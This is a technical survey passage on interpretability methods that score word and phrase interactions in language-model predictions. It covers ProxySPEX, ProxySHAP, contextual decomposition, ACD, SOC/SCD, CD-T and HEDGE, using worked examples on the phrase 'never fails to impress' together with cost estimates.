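Greedy trees find a group by first finding part of it, so ProxySPEX depends on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that strong groups should contain smaller groups that are also strong. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They take the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients and, for each one, form every smaller group that leaves out exactly one word. The rate is the share of these smaller groups that are also in the top k, averaged over all k groups.

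The four largest coefficients in the invented phrase belong to the pair "never, fails", the single words "impress" and "never", and the constant. The pair scores ½ because only one of its two words, "never", is also in the top four. Each single word scores 1 because removing it leaves the constant, which is in the top four. The constant scores 1 by definition. The direct subset rate is the average, (½ + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

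Butler and colleagues took 20 samples each from the film-review and image-captioning tasks and ran SPEX on them until R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every k they tried. Nearly all of the top groups could also be built up one word at a time without leaving the top k.

SPEX doesn't assume a hierarchy, so this is a fair test of that assumption. But only one of the two tasks involves text alone, and its model is DistilBERT, a classifier. No comparable measurement supports the assumption for long answers from a large language model.

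The result is also weaker evidence about language than it may seem, because it doesn't show that the smaller groups within an interaction have a meaning of their own for the model. An effect that appears only when three particular words are all present spreads equally over the Fourier coefficients of the trio and its subgroups. Its direct subset rate is therefore 100%, even though no smaller group has any effect on its own. This spread does help the fitting algorithm, which can find the trio through its parts.

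### How much ProxySPEX saves

On the film reviews and the captioning task, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, the larger model, which was used for captioning, because fitting the trees also takes time. This matters less when each model call takes longer.

The experiments used between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n masks for n features. For 100 features, the upper limit is about a sixth of what SPEX uses at its published settings. A 400-word review needs about 6,900 to 27,700 masks, which takes 12 to 46 minutes at ten calls a second. The number of masks grows faster with length than the number of calls SPEX makes. At 1,000 features, it would be about 20,000 to 80,000, against 43,008 for SPEX. The longest texts tested had 512 words, so the tenfold saving is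 unproven for longer ones.

Butler and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features per input | Model explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph) | 256–512 words | Llama |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

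The paper describes the Llama models inconsistently, as versions with 8 billion parameters in the main text and one with 3 billion in an appendix.

ProxySPEX was more faithful than LASSO, the linear baseline, on all four datasets, by about 15% to 25% on average. Its lead grew with the number of masks, because LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving. We would expect this if the extra masks were revealing interactions that a linear formula can't represent.

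A second test used each method to choose the features whose removal would change the model's output most. For LASSO, these are the features with the largest coefficients. When an explanation includes interactions, the best choice of one feature depends on the others, so Butler and colleagues solved for the whole set at once. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output by over 20% more than removing those chosen with marginal methods. This is stronger evidence than R² alone, because it tests whether the explanation predicts the effect of removing particular words.

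### ProxySHAP: scores from the leaves

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in 2026, also fits boosted trees to a model's outputs but skips the Fourier coefficients. It calculates the chosen interaction index directly from the leaves. The score of a group S with s words is

Σ cⱼ · λ(ℓ, r, u, s), summed over the leaves j whose path asks about every word in S.

Here cⱼ is the leaf's output, ℓ is the number of words that must be absent to reach it, r is the number that must be present, and u is the number of words in S that must be absent. The weight is

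λ(ℓ, r, u, s) = Σᵢ (−1)^(i+u) C(ℓ − u, i) · q(i + u + r), for i from 0 to ℓ − u,

and the choice of index affects only q. For the Shapley interaction index, q(t) = 1/(t − s + 1). For the Banzhaf index, q(t) = (½)^(t−s).

Every path in the small tree asks about both words and no others. Only i = 0 remains in the sum, q is 1, and the weight is −1 if exactly one of the words is absent and 1 otherwise. The score is therefore

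0 × 1 + (−1)(−1) + (−2)(−1) + 1 × 1 = 4.

The leaf formula takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees to compute the interaction for one group, even when the trees are deep. Fourier extraction can produce up to 4,096 coefficients from a tree of depth six and over a million from one of depth ten. On nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found that the leaf formula was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as Fourier extraction, except for triples in trees of depth three, where Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster.

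A tree also gives a score of exactly zero to every group whose words don't all lie on one path. A text of 100 words has 161,700 triples, but a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves with 20 triples each, so at most 1,280 triples can have non-zero scores. ProxySHAP can list the non-zero groups by going through the leaves, without considering the rest.

Avoiding Fourier coefficients can improve accuracy as well as speed. The version of ProxySPEX in this comparison kept enough coefficients to account for 95% of their total squared size. As Thies and colleagues raised that threshold, ProxySPEX's scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's. They gave both methods the same trees with default settings to isolate the effect of the extraction step. However, ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees, so the comparison doesn't show how well it performs with tuning.

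### Correcting the proxy's errors

Even an exact calculation describes the trees, not the language model. ProxySHAP can therefore add a correction. Because interaction scores add up across models,

score for the language model = score for the proxy + score for the proxy's errors.

The errors are the differences between the language model's outputs and the proxy's predictions, and ProxySHAP already has both for every mask it used. It estimates the errors' interactions with SHAP-IQ's sampling method. With this correction, the scores become exact if the language model runs on every possible mask, whereas scores from the proxy alone may still be inexact.

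With a limited number of masks, the correction can make the scores worse. Suppose the proxy gives "never, fails" a score of 3.5 when the true score is 4. The correction must estimate the 0.5 difference, and it makes the score worse if its sampling error is larger than that. This is more likely with longer texts and larger groups, because the method's variance bound grows as nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of k words.

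Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Beyond that, the number of masks should be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, which for triples among 100 words (n = 100, k = 3) means far more than 10,000. In their tests on tabular data, the correction helped with Shapley interactions between pairs for up to 90 features when there were enough masks. For triples, it made results worse above 30 features, even with many masks. For Banzhaf interactions between pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 masks.

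For a text of several hundred words, the proxy alone is usually the better choice, but its settings matter more at that size. For datasets with over 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues got better results with 2,000 trees of depth three than with the default 100 trees of depth six.

### What the 54 datasets say about text

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exceptions were pairwise interactions among roughly 30 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had lower error if it had enough masks. A regression with a term for every pair of features can also serve as the proxy. It beat the trees on some datasets but becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

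Very little of this evidence concerns language. The datasets are 46 tables, five image tasks, two sets of molecules and one language task. The language task uses the familiar 14-token film reviews, which are short enough for a researcher to run the model on every mask without a proxy.

In 24 of the 54 datasets, including all those with more than 35 features, the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees. This gives a tree proxy an obvious advantage, so the tests with more features are less informative than they look. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of models.

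The ProxySHAP experiments come closest to longer text in a separate test with CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. The captions had about 10 to 30 tokens, and the image patches brought the total to about 60 to 72 features. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX or the regression designed for this task. The correction made it take about ten times as long and didn't improve the result. The evidence for tree proxies on documents of hundreds of words therefore comes from the ProxySPEX experiments.

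### Groups that greedy trees miss

A greedy tree can miss a strong pair if neither word has an effect on average. Change the small example so that "never" and "fails" each lower the output by 2 alone but cancel out completely together:

| "never" | "fails" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | −2 |
| absent | present | −2 |
| present | present | 0 |

The interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, as strong as before. But the average output is −1 with or without "never", and also with or without "fails", so a question about either word alone does not reduce the error. This pattern is called exclusive-or because the output changes when exactly one of the two words is present.

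If the input also contains 98 other words that have no effect, then with 1,000 random masks, chance alone produces differences of about 0.06 between the average outputs with and without a word. The algorithm picks the word with the largest difference, so it has about a 2% chance of starting with "never" or "fails". If it did start with "never", its next question would be about "fails".

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that when the target is an exclusive-or of two features among 100, a greedy tree fitted to about 7,400 examples leaves at least 70% of the variation unexplained on average. Even seven million examples don't guarantee that less than half is left unexplained. The paper also proves a lower bound for ensembles of greedy trees. Butler and colleagues saw the problem with boosted trees, which worked well on a hierarchical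 function but did poorly on an artificial function built from ten random groups of five features, with no strong subgroups.

*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that considering two levels of questions together can recover an exclusive-or pair where a greedy algorithm picks an irrelevant feature. For 100 words, this could mean checking up to 4,950 pairs at each step, but it requires no additional model calls.

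Exact cancellation is probably rare in real text. If "never" lowered the output by 1 instead of 2 in this example, its average effect would be 0.5, far above chance. The high direct subset rate also suggests that exact cancellation is rare. If such a group matters a great deal, the proxy's R² on new masks will be low. If it accounts for only a few percent of the variation, R² will hardly change, and SPEX is more likely to find it because it doesn't build groups up from their parts.

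### Accurate proxies can still give wrong scores

If a proxy matched the language model's output on every mask, all its interaction scores would be correct, because every index is calculated from those outputs. If the match is good but imperfect, the scores can have larger errors than one might expect.

The eight outputs of the invented phrase have a variance of 2.48, so a proxy with an R² of 0.9 has a mean squared error of 0.248. The squared errors of its Fourier coefficients add up to the same number, but R² doesn't show how the error is divided among them. If it all falls on one pair, that pair's coefficient is off by 0.5 and its Banzhaf interaction by 2. The score for "never, fails" could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.5, and the score for "fails, impress" could be 1.5 instead of −0.5. If the error is spread evenly over all eight coefficients, each pair's interaction is off by only 0.7.

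Research on other models suggests that this concern is real. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, their SHAP rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree models often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree model's rating is based mainly on prior convictions and the linear model's mainly on age.

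This is only indirect evidence about proxies, because the models classified tabular data and "the same predictions" meant the same yes/no labels. Two models can agree on a label while giving probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99. A proxy has to match the numerical outputs on thousands of masks, which is much stricter. Thackshanaramana also argues that models of the same type have the same SHAP values if they converge on the same function, which supports treating a close enough proxy as safe. Still, the study gives a reason to fit a second kind of proxy, such as a regression with pair terms, and to distrust any group that appears in only one proxy.

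Like SPEX, ProxySPEX uses masks that nearly all hide about half the words, so its R² can also miss errors on texts with only a few words missing. Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting the coefficients into Shapley interactions, but these depend heavily on nearly complete and nearly empty texts, which the trees were not trained on. ProxySHAP avoids this by first choosing at random how many words to leave visible, then choosing which ones.

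Checking ten of the strongest pairs near the full text takes at most 31 model calls. Computing their discrete derivatives with all other words visible lets every pair share the call on the unmasked text. The proxy's predictions for the same masks should give similar derivatives. If they don't, its scores are unreliable for the full text.

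## Building a hierarchy upward by merging neighbouring words

SPEX and the tree-based methods return a list of groups that someone still has to arrange for a reader. Agglomerative clustering arranges the groups as it forms them. It starts with each word as its own group, scores every pair of neighbouring groups by how strongly they belong together, merges the highest-scoring pair, and repeats until one group remains. A text of n words takes n − 1 merges, and the sequence of merges forms the hierarchy.

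In the invented phrase, "never" and "fails" have an interaction of 4, while "fails" and "impress" have an interaction of −1, so the method merges "never" and "fails" first. In the resulting hierarchy, "never fails" contributes 1 and "impress" contributes 2, which add up to the whole phrase's 3, so the interaction at the remaining merge is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

The connecting rule, which allows only neighbours to merge, keeps the search small. A 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken stretches of words, and the procedure scores at most 74 of them: the 20 single words, the 19 neighbouring pairs, and one or two new candidates after each merge until two groups remain.

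The best-known method of this kind is agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018). Its scores come from inside the network instead of from masked texts.

### Splitting every layer into two parts

Contextual decomposition, the scoring method in ACD, runs the intact text through the network and splits each activation (the number a unit passes on) into β, the part due to the chosen words, and γ, everything else. The two always add up to the real activation. At the last layer, β is the chosen words' contribution to the logit.

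Each type of layer needs its own rule. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the bias. The weights apply to β and γ separately, and Singh and colleagues divide the bias in proportion to the size of the results:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

A ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its rule applies the ReLU to β alone and gives γ the remainder:

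β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

A unit that responds to praise might receive 2 from "good", −3 from "not" and a bias of 1. The total is 0, so the unit outputs 0. If "good" is the chosen word, it gets two fifths of the bias, so β = 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

| Chosen words | β, γ after the linear step | β, γ after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2.4, −2.4 | 2.4, −2.4 |
| not | −2.4, 2.4 | 0, 0 |
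| not, good | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Good" keeps its positive score although the unit's output is zero. The pair scores 0, which is 2.4 less than the sum of its two words' scores, so the decomposition gives a negative interaction. Masking gives a similar result. The unit's output is 1 with neither word, 3 with only "good", 0 with only "not" and 0 with both, so the interaction is 0 − 3 − 0 + 1 = −2.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose "never" contributes 3 to a unit, "fails" contributes 2, and the bias is −4. The unit outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so masking gives an interaction of 1. The bias rule gives "never" a score of 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and "fails" a score of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. These add up to the pair's score of 1, so the interaction is 0. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this kind of error in the original version of contextual decomposition,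 which can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

### The original results on LSTMs

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in nearly all language models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what the method was for.

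An LSTM repeatedly multiplies signals from the current word by signals from earlier words. Murdoch and colleagues expanded each product and credited the phrase only with terms that involve no outside words. For curved functions such as tanh, they averaged the effect of adding the phrase's part before and after the other parts, as SHAP does with words. With two parts, the phrase gets

β′ = ½[tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)].

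In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four comparison methods rated "favorite" as negative or neutral. For single words in film reviews, contextual decomposition's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for the next best method.

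Singh and colleagues replaced the averaging with the simpler ReLU rule because the averaged version gave implausibly large scores to irrelevant regions in deep image networks. They report that the change made little difference on their smaller text model.

### How ACD grows phrases

ACD keeps its candidate groups in a priority queue, a list from which the highest-ranked items come out first:

1. Score every word by contextual decomposition and put it in the queue with that score as its priority.
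2. Remove the groups at or above the 90th percentile of priority, and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each removed group by one adjacent word, and put the longer phrases in the queue. Each one's priority is its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the hierarchy includes every word.

The setting is the 90th percentile for text and the 95th for images. The paper's prose describes this step as taking all groups "within k%" of the highest-scoring one, which isn't quite the same rule.

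Suppose contextual decomposition gave the invented phrase the scores in the original table. "Impress" leaves the queue first, with a priority of 2, and "fails impress" enters the queue with −1 − 2 = −3. "Never" leaves next, at −1, and "never fails" enters with 1 − (−1) = 2. "Never fails" then leaves the queue and is extended to the whole phrase, which enters with 3 − 1 = 2, so "fails impress" never becomes part of the hierarchy.

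This joining score doesn't measure interaction alone, because it includes the added word's own effect. If "a" scores 0, "superb" scores 3 and the two words don't interact, extending "a" to "a superb" still has a priority of 3. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), a later review by the same group, defines the interaction score as the combined group's score minus the scores of the original groups, which would correct for this. But when it describes the algorithm, it still subtracts only one group's score.

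One decomposition takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network, so building the hierarchy for a 20-word sentence takes the equivalent of roughly a hundred runs, compared with thousands for SPEX.

### Diagnosing a wrong prediction

Singh and colleagues used ACD to investigate a mistake by an LSTM that classified film reviews with 86.2% accuracy. The LSTM had called a negative review positive. In the hierarchy, "a great ensemble cast" had a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" had a negative one, both correct. The score became wrong only when ACD merged the two phrases. They concluded that the LSTM had probably learned an incorrect positive interaction between the phrases.

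A list of word scores couldn't have shown that the error occurred at that point. But a positive total is not enough to show an interaction, because a strongly positive phrase can outweigh a mildly negative one by simple addition. To show an interaction, the joined score would have to exceed the sum of the two phrases' scores. Running the LSTM on each phrase separately, or replacing "great ensemble cast" with another compliment, would also have been an easy way to check the diagnosis. The rest of the evidence for ACD on text is mostly lists of sensible-looking phrases and a small study of human readers. Chen and colleagues later reported that HEDGE found better phrases on the same kind of network.

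### Should a phrase's score depend on its sentence?

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argue that contextual decomposition fails at its central task. To measure what joining two phrases adds, we need a score for each phrase on its own. If the first phrase's score already reflects the second, it includes part of their interaction before they are joined. A phrase should therefore keep its score when the words around it change.

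Neither version of contextual decomposition meets this condition. In the original, γ appears in the formula for β at every nonlinear function. In ACD, γ affects how the bias is divided. For example, in the unit that responds to praise, "good" scores 2.4 in "not good" but 3 in "a good", where "a" contributes nothing and "good" gets the whole bias. The difference is small in one unit, but it feeds into every later layer.

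Jin and colleagues define a phrase's importance as the average change in the model's output when the phrase is hidden, taken over many possible surrounding words. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" using one neighbour on each side, they replace "is" and "interesting" with other plausible words and measure the effect of hiding "very" each time.

### SOC and SCD

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this definition directly. A language model trained on the classifier's own training data proposes K replacements for the nearest N words. For each replacement, SOC runs the classifier with the phrase present and with padding in its place:

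φ(p) = (1/K) Σ [s(sampled text with p) − s(sampled text with p padded)].

Here p is the phrase and s is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. SOC needs only model outputs, so it works with any architecture.

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the layer-by-layer split but averages at every nonlinear function σ:

β′ = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)],

where h is the total input to the function in each sampled text. In the unit that responds to praise, "good" contributes β = 2. If the two samples are "not good" and "a good", then h is 0 and 3. The differences are 0 − 0 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, so "good" scores 1 in both sentences.

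Jin and colleagues used K = 20 samples and a neighbourhood width of N = 10. SOC runs the model twice per sample, so each phrase takes 40 calls. Scoring 74 phrases in a 20-word sentence therefore takes 2,960 calls, or about five minutes at ten calls a second, plus the work of generating the samples. SCD runs each sampled text once and then does the decomposition. More samples gave better results, and so did a wider neighbourhood up to a point. Replacing the neighbours with padding took less computation but gave clearly worse results.

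The tests used BERT and an LSTM. For film reviews, Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear classifier, and phrase scores with human ratings of each phrase's sentiment. The table gives the correlations.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
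| Hiding the phrase once | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Running the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP (adds up word scores) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On BERT, both replacements did far better than the methods they were meant to correct. ACD also did much worse than the original decomposition on the LSTM, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that the new rules made little difference on small text models. But GradSHAP, which does not model interactions, matched SCD on BERT's phrases. All these correlations measure agreement with people or with another classifier, and a faithful score should disagree with the human rating when BERT misreads a phrase.

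Running the phrase alone, as LS-Tree does, takes one call and nearly matched SOC on the LSTM's phrases. But a model's output on a fragment can be unrelated to how it treats the same words in a sentence. Jin and colleagues showed this by training an LSTM on the ordinary reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. It was just as accurate on full reviews, but the correlations for running phrases alone fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55.

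SOC and SCD only score phrases, so they need a hierarchy from another source. For the film reviews, Jin and colleagues used the parse trees supplied with the dataset. For a second task, which was to identify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related, they used ACD's clustering. This procedure picked out "a sister" followed by a person's name as the LSTM's evidence for a sibling relation, while the original decomposition missed it.

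### What averaging the context away loses

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a context-independent score is a global explanation. It describes a model's average behaviour, which can conflict with its behaviour on a particular text. In "never fails to impress", adding "fails" to the other words raises the output by 2. Suppose a sampler also replaces "never" with "often" and "always", and "fails" lowers the output by 2 in both cases. SOC then gives "fails" a score of −0.67, the average of 2, −2 and −2.

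A negative score for "fails" is a sensible starting point for a hierarchy, because the reader sees a negative word become part of a positive phrase. But it is the wrong way to judge which words kept this review positive, since deleting "fails" because of that score would make the output worse.

The average also depends on the sampler, which has to produce words that fit the phrase. If a phrase nearly always appears in hostile reviews, the sampled words around it will mostly be hostile too. In a long document, replacing ten words on either side of the phrase leaves most of the context unchanged, so the score still partly depends on that context.

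### Transformers need their own rules

ACD can't be applied to a new architecture until someone writes a decomposition rule for each kind of layer in it. The hard part of a transformer is attention. Attention compares each token's "query" with the "keys" of other tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax (a function that makes them positive and sum to 1), and uses these to average the tokens' "values". The chosen words can affect the queries, the keys and the values.

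Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, supply such rules in a method called CD-T. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the bias-splitting rule covers them. For the rest,

β(scores) = β(key) · β(query) / √d

β(weights) = softmax(β(scores))

β(output) = β(weights) · β(value),

where d is the length of the key, and γ is always the true total minus β. Any product that mixes chosen and other words therefore goes to γ. Some of the consequences are odd. If the chosen words contribute nothing to the scores, the softmax still returns equal positive weights, 0.25 each for four tokens, and β gets the credit for them.

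Each decomposition takes about as much computation as one run of the model and less than three times the memory. Over many layers, β and γ can grow large with opposite signs and make the calculation unstable. Hsu and colleagues then set one of them to zero and the other to their sum, which preserves the total but loses the split.

CD-T was designed to find circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task, not to build phrase hierarchies. On three tasks, using GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, it recovered the attention heads that researchers had identified by hand, with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while an older method often took hours. The match with the hand-identified heads is good evidence that the rules track something real inside small transformers. It doesn't show whether they give good phrase scores, and the results for ACD on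 BERT are discouraging. Ju and colleagues found that ACD's AOPC averaged 47.9 over two datasets, below the 52.5 for hiding one word at a time.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) decompose a prediction by working backward from the answer token, so one forward and one backward pass score every token. They note that forward decomposition needs a separate pass for each part of the input, which takes too much computation when there are many parts. They tested their method on current models, including Llama 3.1 and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. On film reviews with Llama, keeping only the tokens it ranked highest preserved the prediction much better than keeping those ranked highest by a forward decomposition, scoring 99.5 against 69.7. But each token's score is its embedding multiplied by a vector that the method computes once, so a group's score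 is the sum of its tokens' scores and contains no interaction for clustering to use.

### Merges that cannot be undone

A merging procedure never separates two groups it has joined. If noise made "fails impress" look like the strongest pair in the invented phrase, "never fails" could not form a group at any level. Chen and colleagues tried an upward version of their own method on "a waste of good performance". It brought "waste" and "good" together only at the last merge, so "waste of good" never formed. They argue that scores are least reliable at the bottom of the hierarchy, where there are the most groups, and that the errors then accumulate.

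This was one example on an LSTM, and other results favour merging. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, merge neighbours using Shapley values, which they calculate from masked inputs, so the method works on any network. The joining score for groups a and b is

|Bₐᵦ| / (|Bₐᵦ| + interactions with the outer neighbours + |φₐ| + |φᵦ|),

where Bₐᵦ is the interaction between the groups and φ is each group's own Shapley value. Dividing in this way favours pairs whose effect comes mainly from being together, which avoids the problem with "a superb". The price is at least 1,000 samples to get stable Shapley values, and BERT needed more than the other networks.

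Zhang and colleagues tested the phrases by scattering the words of each sentence's most important phrase and measuring how far the predicted class's probability fell. On BERT, the average fall was 0.037 for their method and 0.033 for HEDGE; on an LSTM, it was 0.036 and 0.004. The BERT difference is too small to show which method is better, especially since Chen and colleagues had reported 0.124 for HEDGE on BERT with the same dataset. A stronger result comes from 2,048 artificial functions with known groups of inputs, where merging recovered 98% of the groups and HEDGE recovered 50%. Upward merging can therefore work, but it depends heavily on a good joining score.

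The resulting trees bore little resemblance to a parser's. On film reviews, BERT's trees overlapped with the parser's by 17.7 on a 100-point scale, barely above the 16.3 for random trees. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the overlap was 36.1, against 15.1 for random trees. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the merging, but a parse would clearly have given a different explanation.

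When only neighbouring groups can merge, two separated words can't form a group of their own, whatever joining score is used. In "the film is really not so much bad as bland", Mahé detected an interaction between "not" and "bad". Merging neighbours can group them only with "so much" included, and the phrase's score then includes whatever those words add. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a pair of distant groups would have scored higher than the neighbours they merged. Over the first five merges on film reviews, this happened at most 3% of the time with BERT but up to 19% with an LSTM. These reviews were short, single sentences. In a prompt made of several documents, two sentences that jointly determine the answer may be pages apart, and they could share a group only once it also contained everything between them.

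## Splitting a text from the top down at its weakest interaction

Merging has to start from single words, and a word's useful partner may be several words away, with words in between that contribute nothing. HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, instead starts with the whole text as one span, cuts it where the two sides interact least, and keeps cutting until only single words remain. Words that depend strongly on each other should then stay together until late in the process, even if other words stand between them. HEDGE needs only the model's outputs on masked text, not a parser or access to the network's internals.

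### Choosing where to cut

A text of n words has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring words, and each gap is a possible cut. HEDGE repeats the same steps n − 1 times:

1. Take every span in the current division of the text, and every gap inside it.
2. For each gap, measure the interaction between the part of the span to its left, a, and the part to its right, b.
3. Make the one cut, anywhere in the text, with the lowest interaction.
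4. Record the new division as the next level of the hierarchy.

The interaction is a Shapley interaction index in which the features are spans instead of words. An exact index would average over every combination of the other spans, which takes too many model calls. Chen and colleagues assume that a phrase interacts mostly with its neighbours, so they use only the nearest spans as context. In their experiments, this means two spans, one on each side. The score is

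φ(a, b) = Σ w(S) [v(S + a + b) − v(S + a) − v(S + b) + v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the neighbouring spans, including the empty set. The weight is

w(S) = |S|! (k − |S|)! / (k + 1)!,

where |S| is the number of spans in S and k is the number of neighbours available. With two neighbours, the weights are 1/3 for showing neither, 1/6 for showing only the left one, 1/6 for showing only the right one, and 1/3 for showing both. A span at the edge of the text has one neighbour, and the two weights are then 1/2 each. The whole text has no neighbours, so the first cut depends on a single discrete derivative. Padding replaces all the words outside a, b and S.

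### Scoring a span

A separate formula gives each span the score that the reader sees. HEDGE runs the model on the span alone and calculates the margin

ψ(span) = p(ŷ | span) − max p(y | span), taken over all labels y other than ŷ,

where ŷ is the label the model predicted for the full text. If a three-label classifier gives a span probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first label is the predicted one, the span scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A negative score means that the span alone would receive a different label. With two labels, the margin is simply 2p − 1.

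HEDGE does not use the margin to choose its cuts, so it could build a good hierarchy and give the spans misleading scores, or the reverse.

### The method on "never fails to impress"

This example uses the invented scores for the phrase, with "to" restored as a word that has no effect. The first round compares three cuts:

| First cut | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| never / fails to impress | 3 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 | 5 |
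| never fails / to impress | 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 | 0 |
| never fails to / impress | 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 | 0 |

Two cuts tie. Taking the first leaves "never fails" and "to impress". In the second round, cutting "to / impress" scores 0. Cutting "never / fails" scores 4 with "to impress" hidden and 5 with it visible, an average of 4.5. HEDGE therefore splits "to impress" next and "never fails" last. Choosing the other tied cut would also leave "never fails" until last.

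If the invented scores are logits, the margins are as follows:

| Level | Spans and their scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | never fails to impress: 0.91 |
| 2 | never fails: 0.46; to impress: 0.76 |
| 3 | never fails: 0.46; to: 0; impress: 0.76 |
| 4 | never: −0.46; fails: −0.76; to: 0; impress: 0.76 |

Reading from the bottom, two negative words combine into a positive phrase, which is what a list of word scores could not show.

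At level 2, however, the margins total 1.22, while the whole phrase scores 0.91. This apparent negative interaction between "never fails" and "to impress" comes from the probability scale. On the logit scale, the two spans contribute 1 and 2, and the phrase scores exactly 3. HEDGE also uses probabilities to choose its cuts, and on that scale the three possible first cuts score about 0.91, −0.16 and −0.16. The hierarchy is the same on both scales here, but the choice of scale could change it if the scores were closer.

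### What the weakest cut leaves out

The score of a first cut is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups with words on both sides. Cutting after "never" separates "never" from "fails" (4), "never" from "impress" (0) and the trio (1), for a total of 5. Cutting after "fails" separates "fails" from "impress" (−1), "never" from "impress" (0) and the trio (1), for a total of 0. HEDGE prefers the second cut, although it breaks two nonzero interactions, because their coefficients cancel.

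However, the sum lets HEDGE keep distant words together without testing them as a pair. In Mahé's example, "not so much bad as bland", every cut between "not" and "bad" breaks their interaction. If that interaction is strongly positive and nothing cancels it, HEDGE will cut elsewhere first and keep "not so much bad" as a span. The span includes "so much" because every group in HEDGE is an unbroken stretch of text.

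### The number of model calls

A cut with two neighbouring spans as context needs 16 outputs: four combinations of neighbours, each with four combinations of a and b. After t − 1 cuts, n − t gaps remain, so scoring every remaining gap in every round means scoring n(n − 1)/2 cuts in total. The published formula therefore takes at most 8n(n − 1) model calls:

| Words | Cuts scored | Model calls, at most | Time at ten calls a second |
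|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 3,040 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 79,200 | 2.2 hours |
| 256 | 32,640 | 522,240 | 14.5 hours |

For 20 words, this is close to the 2,960 calls that SOC needs to score the candidates for a hierarchy built from the bottom up. For very short texts, HEDGE saves little over exhaustive search. The four-word phrase uses 14 of the 16 possible masks.

A program that reuses scores can make far fewer calls on long texts. A cut changes the context only for the two new spans and the spans next to them, so all other scores remain valid. If the cuts always fall near the middle of a span, a text of 256 words takes roughly 100,000 calls. If HEDGE splits off one word at a time from the end of a long span, it has to rescore the rest of that span each time, and most of the saving disappears.

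Scoring the spans adds very few calls to the total, since a finished hierarchy has 2n − 1 spans and each takes one call. Chen and colleagues describe the computation as O(n), meaning that it grows in proportion to the length of the text. That is correct for the span scores but leaves out the search for cuts, which accounts for nearly all the calls.

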